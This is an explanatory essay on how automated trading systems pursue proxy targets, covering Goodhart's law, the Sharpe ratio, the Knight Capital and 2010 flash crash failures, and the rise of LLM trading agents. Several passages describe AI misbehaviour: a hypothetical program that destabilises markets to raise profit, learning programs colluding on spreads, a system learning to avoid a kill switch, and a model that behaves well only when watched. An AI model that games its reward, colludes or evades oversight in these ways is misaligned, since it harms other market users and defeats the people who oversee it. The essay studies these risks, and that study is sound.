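# What the failures of automated trading show about agents that pursue proxies

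## What automated trading systems are told to aim at

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other assets without a person choosing each trade. Such a program needs something it can measure, such as profit, a price or a share of the day's trading. The people who deploy it usually want something harder to measure, such as a pension that lasts. The measurable quantity is then a *proxy* for what they want, and it becomes the program's *target* when they build the program to pursue it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody pursues it as a target. Trading offers an unusually long record of this because programs have pursued proxies there for decades, with real money and against rivals.

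### Orders, prices and borrowed money

An *order* is an instruction to buy or sell. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order trades at whatever price is available. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in a list ranked by price, called the *order book*. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $10.00, and the book has offers to sell 200 shares at $10.02 and another 500 at $10.05. The two-cent gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price is the *spread*. Someone who sends a market order to buy 400 shares gets 200 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.05, an average of $10.035, and the lowest remaining offer to sell is now three cents higher. Large orders move the price against the person who sends them, so big investors use *execution algorithms*, programs that split a large order into small ones and send them to market according to a rule.

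A *market maker* continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. Buying at $10.00 and selling at $10.02 earns two cents a share, provided the price does not drop in between. When market makers fear a drop, they widen the spread, and many are free to withdraw their offers altogether. When they do, few offers remain in the order book, and a market order of the same size moves the price much further.

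*Leverage* is the ratio of the assets an investor holds to the investor's own money. A fund that borrows $40 million and adds $10 million of its own can hold $50 million of assets, a leverage of five. If those assets lose 4% of their value, the fund loses $2 million, a fifth of its own money. Its lenders may then ask for some of their money back, which forces the fund to sell while prices are falling. Leverage is common among hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for large investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls it high by historical standards.

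Hedge funds run many of the automated systems that decide what to buy. Banks and brokers run execution algorithms for clients, including pension funds. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs react in thousandths of a second or less, do much of the market making. Since 2026, private customers of an ordinary broker have also been able to run a new kind of trading program.

### Four kinds of system

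The oldest kind of automated trading system follows fixed rules. A programmer writes a rule, such as "buy in New York whenever the same share costs more in London", and the program follows it even in conditions the programmer never imagined. Programs like this spread through the exchanges from the 1980s, and many execution algorithms still work this way.

To build a fitted model, people choose the general form of a forecast and a measure of success, and a computer works out the numbers from past data, such as how far a share that fell last week tends to recover this week. The measure of success sets the model's target, so a poor choice of measure affects every number in the model. "Quant" hedge funds have traded on such models since the 1980s. Most of the best-documented trouble with automated trading from 2007 to 2012 involved fixed rules or fitted models.

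Reinforcement learners try actions and come to repeat the ones that earned more reward, without being given a rule or a forecast. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes a common version, Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of estimates of what each action pays in each situation. Suppose the entry for buying after a 1% fall is 10 cents a share, and the program buys and makes 20 cents. If new experience has a weight of one tenth, the entry moves to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 cents. (The full method also counts the value of the situation the program is in after the trade.) A second setting controls how often the program tries something other than its current best action, and this rate usually falls as the estimates improve. The designer specifies the reward and the available actions, but the program develops its strategy through trial and error and may arrive at one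 the designer never thought of.

Nobody knows how much of today's trading comes from reinforcement learners. Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, and Goldstein's own evidence comes from simulated markets. Conclusions about these systems therefore rest far more on simulations than on data from real markets.

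LLM agents are the newest kind of automated trading system. A large language model (LLM), the sort of system behind ChatGPT, becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, in this case for reading market data and placing orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the usual published design as a small firm in software, in which separate agents act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader and pass their work along. According to the paper, these agents differ from earlier systems because they can adapt and can use context in ordinary language, such as news stories. The target can also be given in ordinary language. A customer may type "grow this account without big losses", and what counts as a big loss then depends on the model's general training, which nobody carried out with that account in mind.

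### How far LLM agents have spread

By late 2026 LLM agents were common in finance but rarely decided trades. The best figures for institutions come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of British firms that the Bank published with the Financial Conduct Authority, the markets regulator, on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and the detailed questions on agents were in a full questionnaire that 105 of them completed. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. But the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Some 46% of firms had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain steps, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.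 No more than 9% used agents to execute trades or planned to within the coming year.

These answers are self-reported, and the sample is small. The question was also about AI agents, so a bank whose fixed-rule programs trade all day could truthfully answer that none of its agents executes trades. The upward trend in AI use is clear enough, though. DIGIT reports that 86% of firms use some form of AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warn that the three samples differ. Like the British firms, the large trading houses JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* story of 13 November relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

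Private customers have gone further. The American broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, a count that presumably includes price look-ups as well as orders. An agent can use only the money in its own account. In the version built into Robinhood's app, customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, so the number of accounts does not show how many agents trade unsupervised.

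The sums are also small. Robinhood's chief executive said on the company's earnings call in late October that agentic accounts held over $250 million in assets (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). That is roughly $1,700 an account, if the number of accounts had not changed in the intervening month, and less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Wang and Saxena also list RockAlpha, Composer and Nof1.ai among the products through which LLM agents already handle real money or serve retail users.

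### From a pension to an order

Few trading programs directly pursue what anybody ultimately wants. They usually pursue the last in a chain of several proxies. For example, a saver who wants a secure retirement pays into a fund. She cannot observe how secure her retirement will be, so her adviser judges the fund on its Sharpe ratio. To get a high ratio, the fund's managers have a program test thousands of trading strategies on past data and keep the one with the highest simulated profit. When that strategy calls for the sale of a million shares, an execution algorithm sells them under a rule that keeps its sales to 10% of the market's trading volume.

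The *Sharpe ratio* is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government bill pays), divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, which measures how widely it varies. The American economist William Sharpe proposed it in 1966, and Treasury Today's *Sharpe ratio* (2010) calls it the most commonly used measure of risk-adjusted performance. Suppose the risk-free rate is 3% and a fund returns 4%, 8% and 12% in three successive years. Its excess returns of 1, 5 and 9 points average 5 and have a standard deviation of 4, so its Sharpe ratio is 5 / 4 = 1.25. A second fund returns −1%, 11% and 23%. Its excess returns of −4, 8 and 20 points have a higher average, 8, but their standard deviation is 12, so its ratio is only 0.67.

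An investor may reasonably prefer the first fund because leverage can raise its return. If the investor doubles the stake with money borrowed at the risk-free rate, the average excess return doubles to 10 and the standard deviation doubles to 8. The ratio stays at 1.25, and the investor now earns more than the second fund does, with smaller swings. This is why professionals care so much about the ratio and why a high ratio tends to attract borrowing.

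A fund with a high Sharpe ratio can still be bad for the saver's retirement, most obviously when large losses are rare. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes might show excess returns of 4, 5 and 6 points in three quiet years, which gives a very high ratio of 5. If it loses 40 points in the fourth year, its average over all four is −6.25. Nothing in the first three years' figures indicated that loss. The order of returns also matters to her, but with a constant risk-free rate it doesn't affect the ratio. If she retires with $100,000 and takes out $20,000 at the end of each year, while the fund returns −20%, 10% and 20%, she has $35,200 left after three years. If the same returns came in the opposite order, she would have $52,000.

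The program's simulated profit differs from the fund's ratio in other ways. It isn't adjusted for risk, so the winning strategy may simply be the riskiest. A strategy can also do well in a *backtest*, a simulation on past data, because it matches accidents of those data, and then fail on new data. Choosing such a strategy is called *overfitting*. Many backtests also fill every order at the recorded price, although a real order would have moved that price, as the 400 shares did above.

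The execution algorithm is even further removed from the saver. Its rule sets only the pace of selling, at about 10% of trading volume, whatever the price. If 500,000 shares change hands in a minute, it sells about 50,000. Volume is a sensible proxy for how easily the market can absorb a sale, since trading is usually heavy when there are many buyers, but it can also be heavy because many holders want to get out. The program could then keep exactly to its 10% while the sale brought in far less than the backtest assumed, and nothing in its code would detect the shortfall.

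### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The gaps in this chain differ in kind and need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

- *Regressional*: whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects noise. A broker keeps the execution algorithm with the lowest costs last month, and part of its low cost was a calm month.
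- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Shares with higher dividends relative to their price have tended to do well, so a program buys the very highest, and gets companies whose price has collapsed because a dividend cut is coming.
- *Causal*: the action of the person pursuing the proxy destroys the relationship. A fund notices that it did best in months when it traded little, and caps its programs' orders; but calm markets had produced both the profits and the light trading, and the cap produces only light trading.
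- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals causes the break. An index fund, whose managers want it to match a published list of shares exactly, buys each newcomer on the day it joins the list. Other traders buy the day before and sell to the fund at a higher price. The fund matches its index and its savers pay.

The regressional form is the mildest, and arithmetic can correct for much of it. Suppose the true differences in cost between the broker's algorithms have a standard deviation of 1 cent a share, the differences due to a month's luck have a standard deviation of 3 cents, and both are normally distributed. The best estimate of an algorithm's true advantage is then 1 / (1 + 9), or a tenth, of the measured one. An algorithm that looked 10 cents better than average is probably about 1 cent better, so the broker still chose well but should expect a smaller saving. Demski and Garrabrant's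 *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range in ways that are hard to predict from data inside it.

Whether hard pursuit of a proxy disappoints or does damage depends partly on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, a 2024 paper, studies the simplest case, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. When the discrepancy follows a power law, in which huge values are far more common, and has a thicker tail than the goal, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top values of M. Market prices jump much more often than a normal distribution allows, so a trader can't safely assume that the discrepancy is normally distributed.

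Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together, and it is difficult to work out which of them caused a particular loss. Ideally a researcher would run one program with two different targets in the same market on the same day, but real markets seldom permit that. The next best thing is a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside the researcher's control changes one condition for some traders or shares but not others. If an exchange moved companies A to K onto new software a month before companies L to Z, the second group would show roughly what would have happened to the first without the change. Most trading failures have no such comparison group, and the public record of them leans towards losses large enough to bring in investigators. Order records can show what a program did, often to the fraction of a second, but they usually can't settle what it would have done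 with a different target.

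## Three readings of the trading record

The record doesn't settle what caused many of the trading failures, and people have drawn different lessons from them. Some see a warning that any system with a narrow target will cause unintended harm, and that faster or more capable systems will cause more of it. Others point out that the markets kept running, and take this as evidence that people can govern fast autonomous systems once they build the right controls. Sceptics think we can learn little about modern AI from these old failures, because the programs followed instructions and people made the mistakes.

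### A warning about narrow targets

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a warning from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In his account in *Superintelligence* (2014), a large fund was selling futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, through an algorithm that set its pace by trading volume. High volume was supposed to indicate plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders were buying the contracts and quickly passing them to one another, which raised the volume. The algorithm therefore sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall the algorithm caused.

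The people who chose the rule relied on an assumption about volume, and the program kept following the rule after that assumption had failed. Bostrom's point therefore holds even without a bug in the program. He also stressed that simple programs can produce unexpected results when they interact, even if each one works as intended.

Jonathan Hall (2024) made a similar argument about profit in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to British financial stability. He applied Goodhart's law to the rewards that designers give to trading systems. Traders pursue returns, while the public wants a stable market with accurate prices. These goals are often compatible, since a trader who buys an underpriced share makes money and also pushes its price towards its value. But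 a trader who expects others to keep selling an underpriced share can profit by selling it too, which drives its price further from its value.

A more capable system can do more harm than a weaker one with the same target, because it can profit from harmful strategies that would lose the weaker one money. Hall imagines a trading program called Flo that learns to predict other traders and profit from their behaviour. Flo might discover that it earns most when markets are unstable, and then act to destabilise them. Suppose it earns $1 million on a quiet day and $5 million on a turbulent one, and one day in ten is turbulent. Its average is $1.4 million a day. Suppose it can also spend $2 million a day on sales that raise the chance of turbulence to 80%. Its average becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 − 2 = $2.2 million, so a program that pursues only profit would make the sales. If a weaker program could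 raise the chance only to 30%, the same sales would cut its average to $0.2 million, and it would earn more by leaving the market alone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, extends the warning to groups of AI systems. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude in ways that harm everyone else. The report also describes feedback loops among systems that react to one another, and gives the 2010 crash as an example. A developer who tests each agent alone would miss such a loop.

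Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June, that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers. She thought this more likely if their objectives drifted away from their original goals or from public policy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee returned in November to the problem of many agents reacting to similar information. Breeden shares Bostrom and Hall's forecast but doesn't base it on the trading record, and her speech mentions no past trading failure.

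The warning is weakest where it extends the record of past programs to more capable ones. The 2010 algorithm took no account of price, and a more capable program might have detected that the buyers had gone. If a failure to detect the problem caused the damage, greater capability could reduce it. But detecting a problem helps only if responding to it serves the program's target. Hall illustrates this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and ends up using the whole universe to do so. Such a machine can have any level of intelligence and still have a foolish goal. Similarly, a sophisticated execution algorithm whose only target was to finish selling by four o'clock could detect that prices were collapsing and keep selling.

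### A model for controlling agents

In May 2026 Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, published an essay called *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI*. According to o16g's *Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a digest for engineers who work with AI agents, the essay shows how the controls on high-frequency trading correspond to deterministic guardrails and automated risk management for agents. A deterministic guardrail is a fixed rule that always gives the same answer in the same situation, which a language model may not do. The digest advises engineers to borrow trading's real-time limits, kill switches that stop a system at once, and audit trails that record what it did.

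This kind of control can work even when the target is bad. Suppose a program tries to buy 40,000 shares and separate code blocks any order above 10,000. The code blocks the order whether the program has misread the market, suffered a software fault or found a clever way to raise its reward. People who favour this approach can therefore accept that every measurable target is imperfect, and even that nobody fully understands how a program makes its choices. They only need to specify in advance which actions are unacceptable and make sure the program cannot alter the code that blocks them.

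Controls can be automatic too, so speed is a weaker objection than it first appears. Bostrom made this point about the 2010 crash, which an automatic pause in futures trading helped to end. The pause worked because its designers had foreseen that events might move too fast for people to respond. Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. She raises the possibility that guardrails like today's circuit breakers and kill switches could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

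Hall found in 2024 that trading firms shared many of the regulators' concerns about AI, because an unpredictable program is bad for a firm's performance. Hall understood that some firms were using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, to look for new trading signals and then putting those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. This lets a firm benefit from a model's discoveries without letting the model place orders. Hall holds the manager responsible if something goes wrong, and a manager who chose a complex model over a simple one can't use the complexity as an excuse.

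Hall's argument about responsibility also shows that good controls involve more than code. British regulators already use rules against market abuse to restrain human traders who might profit from destabilising a market, and Hall suggested that firms could train AI systems to respect the same rules. The suggestion drew on a 2022 paper in which Anthropic, an AI company, trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". But Hall wanted tests of whether such a system valued compliance itself or had only learned to avoid getting caught, since both would behave well under observation.

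Still, a limit only stops behaviour that somebody thought to forbid. Suppose two market-making programs each learn to keep a spread of four cents when competition would have brought it down to two. Their orders and positions are small and they send each other no messages, so they can pass every check while their customers pay twice as much to trade. An audit trail would record each price, but an investigator would have to work out that the prices were too high. Firms could add a rule about spreads, but somebody would first have to recognise the problem and decide what a fair spread was.

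Another difficulty with saying that trading learned from its failures is that the failures had to happen first. That is tolerable when a mistake costs a firm some money and everybody can trade again the next morning, but it would be a poor way to discover the limits of a system that could do permanent damage. Breeden emphasizes watching the whole market and asks whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what agents do. She also notes that existing regulation was not written with autonomous agents in mind.

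### A poor guide to systems that learn

On the sceptical view, the older programs differ from learning agents because they followed rules that people wrote. A programmer who writes a rule to sell 10% of trading volume whatever the price has decided to ignore the price. An investigator can read the rule, see what it leaves out and ask who approved it. When a reinforcement learner discovers that wide spreads are profitable, nobody has written that strategy. If most past failures came from written rules, they show how people make mistakes when writing and testing instructions, but provide little evidence about what a learner does when it has a target and is free to find its own methods.

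Itay Goldstein contrasts algorithms that people instruct with algorithms that learn. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) also distinguishes the algorithmic trading of past years from the new agents, which can pursue goals with far less supervision. That distinction is the reporter's and doesn't appear in Breeden's speech.

The sceptical view weakens the case for both of the others. If the old programs were too simple to be good evidence about learners, then the damage they did is only weak evidence that learners will be dangerous, and the success of the controls is equally weak evidence that people can control learners. A kill switch that reliably stops a program with 200 lines of fixed rules hasn't been tested against a system that might learn to avoid triggering it.

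Hardly anyone seems to defend this view in full. Goldstein supplies its main premise but concludes that learners are more worrying than earlier algorithms, partly because learners in simulated markets have come to collude without being told to. The lack of evidence from real markets isn't very reassuring either. In 2024 Hall cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among them, but they mainly used linear and logistic regression, which are simple statistical methods. They seldom used neural networks, so learners had had little opportunity to cause a well-known disaster.

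The argument also depends on a sharper distinction between instructed and learning programs than actually exists. A model fitted to past data may contain a pattern that nobody noticed or intended. Many quant funds were trading on such models in 2007. It would be odd to say that people wrote every mistake in these models, even if they chose the data and the measure of success.

Some causes of failure don't depend on whether people or programs are trading. Hall's example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included winners of the Nobel prize in economics. In the mid-1990s banks and other funds hired mathematicians to pursue similar profits, and one senior trader told Hall, only half joking, "The more you do, the more you make". Financial crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 brought LTCM close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.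 The fund had calculated its risks from data that did not go back to the volatile markets of 1987. People made the decisions at LTCM, but a group of neural networks trained on too short a history could make the same error.

### What changed between Hall's two speeches

Hall's view does not fully match any of these positions. In the 2024 speech, Hall used past failures as warnings, called for controls like those already common in trading, and saw the main danger in systems that did not yet exist. These "deep trading agents", as Hall called them, would be neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies.

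Besides Flo, Hall imagined a program called Val, which compares the price of an asset with an estimate of what it is really worth. Val would begin by learning from past prices and all the relevant data it could read. If it outperformed human traders, investors would move their money to it and similar programs, and the human traders would leave. Prices would become more accurate in normal times, but Hall expected the market to become more brittle, for several reasons.

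A neural network can change its answer abruptly. In a 2014 experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. A small change in market prices might likewise turn a trading program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person can see that the gibbon label is wrong, but even an expert might not know whether the trading program had made an error or found something important.

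Leverage makes such errors more expensive. As more money follows one strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks, and investors have to borrow more to earn the same return. Suppose a strategy earns 2% a year more than the cost of borrowing, and a fund with a leverage of five turns that into 10% on its own money. If competition cuts the margin to 1%, the fund needs a leverage of ten to earn the same. A 4% fall in its assets would then cost it 40% of its own money instead of 20%.

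Hall also expected the programs to become more alike. Human traders can't take in everything, so they focus on different things and make different mistakes. As a result, somebody is often willing to buy when others sell. Once firms agreed on the best way to build a trading model, and the models could process all the available data, firms would have little financial reason to pay for a different kind. Hall described this as an intuition and allowed that AI might make markets more diverse at first. Programs trained on different data, or to succeed over different lengths of time, might also stay different.

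In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Hall still mentioned herding as something to watch for and thought the Bank should keep asking whether it had missed a new kind of risk.

The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists the next speech on the subject, "Principals and Agents", given on 11 November 2026 at a workshop on quantitative finance. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports the speech's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, the willingness of market makers and others to keep offering to trade.

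Hall's list of dangers has changed rather little since 2024. Collusion and amplification were already central then. Liquidity has become more prominent, although the earlier speech had mentioned a simulation by Goldstein and two colleagues in which collusion among learning programs left the market less liquid. The use of AI in trading has changed more. In 2024 an AI system that picked its own trades was mostly a thought experiment, but by November 2026 Robinhood's customers were already using such agents. Large institutions have moved more slowly. In June 2026 Breeden said that trading firms still mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

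### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about causes. A case supports Bostrom's warning if the program did damage while doing exactly what its target required. If somebody installed the wrong software or left out a routine check, better engineering might have prevented the damage, and the target may have had little to do with it. Both kinds of error can contribute to the same crash, so it matters which one would have been enough to cause it alone.

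It also matters how well simulated profits and past returns predict later results. If they predicted them well, the gap between proxy and goal would be small in practice, and firms could rely on careful selection. If they predict them badly, a firm may pick the wrong program even when all its software works.

Competition might correct such mistakes, since a fund that pursues a bad target should lose money and then clients. Hall's story about Val suggests that this correction is limited, because investors reward the programs with the best recent performance, which is itself a proxy. The programs may also all end up using the same strategy. And competition doesn't protect people outside the market if the most profitable strategy harms them.

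The most important evidence for assessing the sceptical view is what learners discover without instruction. If they mostly rediscover strategies that human traders already use, the old record remains a fair guide to their behaviour. If they find ways to collude or manipulate prices, the mistakes are no longer ones that people wrote into the program, and reviewing its instructions won't reveal the danger.

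Venables's argument depends on whether the safeguards have worked. Large crashes are rare, so a few calm years after a new rule may be luck. Better evidence would come from occasions when a safeguard operated, or from natural experiments. Even a safeguard that works well in trading may be hard to copy elsewhere. An exchange can reject an order or stop everybody from trading, and a trading firm usually learns within a day how much money it has lost. An AI agent that runs a business may send emails, hire people and sign contracts, and nobody can halt all of these at once.

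## Was the target at fault? Knight Capital in 2012 and the flash crash of 2010

Two of the best-documented failures in automated trading had different causes. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders, and eventually lost over $460 million, because a technician had missed one computer when installing new software. The old program on that computer had a sensible target but couldn't detect when it had reached it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company's program sold share-index futures into a collapsing market. It appears to have worked exactly as the company had specified, which was to keep up with trading volume and ignore the price. People still disagree about how much of the crash that instruction caused.

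### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled orders for other brokers and also traded for itself, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated the failure and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

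The trouble arose in Knight's order router. A router receives a customer's order, known as the parent, and sends smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it has filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

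When Knight still used Power Peg, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped Power Peg once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could start sending child orders but could not stop. This did no harm as long as nothing activated Power Peg. But a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, had once switched it on, and in 2012 Knight reused that flag for the new code. A "yes" would run the new code on a computer with the new software, but would start Power Peg on a computer that still had the old software.

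Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, beginning on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems began sending a group of staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them when they arrived.

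When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

Senior staff could see a very large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. Several systems fed that account, so the staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Further orders with the reused flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

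In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and would have to buy those back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors gained or lost by trading at those prices.

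Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that. Nobody had connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. Staff were supposed to notice the excess on a screen that did not display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. One of the firm's trading groups had an automatic shut-off that stopped some of its strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such shut-off.

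### A router that could not count

A *control loop* is a process that measures something, compares the result with the desired value, acts on the difference and measures again. A working router is a simple control loop. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. After three purchases, the counter reads 300 and the router has 700 left to buy. After ten, the counter reads 1,000 and the router stops. If the counter is stuck at zero, the router always has 1,000 left to buy, so it keeps buying until somebody disconnects it.

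Goodhart's law does not describe this failure. The target was the 1,000 shares the customer wanted, so the measure matched the goal. Even a target that captured everything the customer cared about would not have helped, because Power Peg would still have carried on after reaching it.

All eight servers received the same kind of order with the same target. The seven with the new code worked, and the one with the old code failed. When technicians put the seven back on the old code, those servers failed too. Most trading failures don't allow such a comparison, and it is very strong evidence that the software, not the target, caused the loss.

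The case for a proxy is stronger among Knight's managers. A rule that had applied for about a year required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and to review how well those controls worked. According to the SEC, Knight's review consisted largely of listing its existing controls and confirming that they functioned as intended. Knight did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A firm can complete such a list and still be unsafe. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether similar errors could occur in others.

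A poor review helps to explain why nobody found the fault in time, but the fault itself caused the loss. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty and described the case as its first under the rule.

Knight's loss is therefore poor evidence for Bostrom's warning about narrow targets and better evidence for Venables's argument for controls. A cap on the firm's total position, enforced by code outside the router, would have stopped the orders without anyone having to work out what was wrong with Power Peg.

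### Selling at 9% of volume

The program that sold futures on 6 May 2010 counted correctly and stopped when it had finished. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released their joint findings on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists them alongside a preliminary version from May, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central passages. The staff did not name the seller, which others later identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed.

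Investors were already nervous that afternoon, largely about Greek debt, and offers to buy were dwindling. At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company owned many shares and sold the futures as a hedge, so that if share prices fell, gains on the futures would offset losses on the shares. It used an execution algorithm whose target was 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

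Over the next 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. The futures price had been drifting down all day, and from about 2:42 it fell nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of what it had held that morning. An automatic rule then paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts during the recovery.

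Many individual shares fell further and recovered later. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the well-known example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so on most days a program with such a target speeds up only when the market can absorb more sales. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

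The rule works less well when many of the buyers intend to resell immediately. Suppose the fund sells 100 contracts to a fast trader, and they pass through two more fast traders before a pension fund buys and keeps them. The program would respond to a volume of 400 contracts, although only 100 have gone to a buyer who is keeping them.

Trading records for the E-mini show how large this difference could be. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every trade over four days, with codes for some 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders because they bought and sold all day but never held much. On 6 May the group accounted for about 29% of trading, or well over a million contracts, yet its combined net position never went much above 4,000. The group could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts, however much it traded.

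### A model of the feedback

The program's own sales added to the volume that set its pace, and a small model shows when this becomes dangerous. Let S(t) be the number of contracts that the program sells in minute t, and B the number that other people would have traded anyway. Fast traders resell each contract from the program k times within the same minute. Total volume is then B + (1 + k)S(t), and the program sells a share p of it in the next minute:

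S(t+1) = p(B + (1 + k)S(t))

If sales settle at a steady level S*, then S(t+1) and S(t) both equal S*, and rearranging gives:

S* = pB / (1 − p(1 + k))

If p = 0.09, B = 10,000 and nobody resells (k = 0), sales settle at 900 / 0.91, or about 989 contracts a minute. If fast traders resell each contract five times, sales settle at 900 / 0.46, or about 1,957. Total volume rises to about 21,700, and the program still sells exactly 9% of it. But it now sells almost 20 contracts for every 100 that other people would have traded without it, about twice as many as when nobody resells.

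Sales never level off once p(1 + k) reaches 1. If p = 0.09, this happens when k is just above 10. With k = 12, a program that started from nothing would sell 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,953 in the second and over 16,000 in the ninth. It would finish selling its 75,000 contracts during the tenth minute.

We can roughly estimate k from the mix of traders. If a share q of all buyers resell immediately and each contract goes to a random buyer, the average number of resales, k, is q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q). On 6 May, high-frequency traders and slower market makers together accounted for about 38% of E-mini trading, which gives a k of only 0.6.

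| Share of buyers who resell at once | Resales per contract (k) | Program's sales settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 989 a minute |
| 38% | 0.6 | 1,051 a minute |
| 83% | 5 | 1,957 a minute |
| 90% | 9 | 9,000 a minute |
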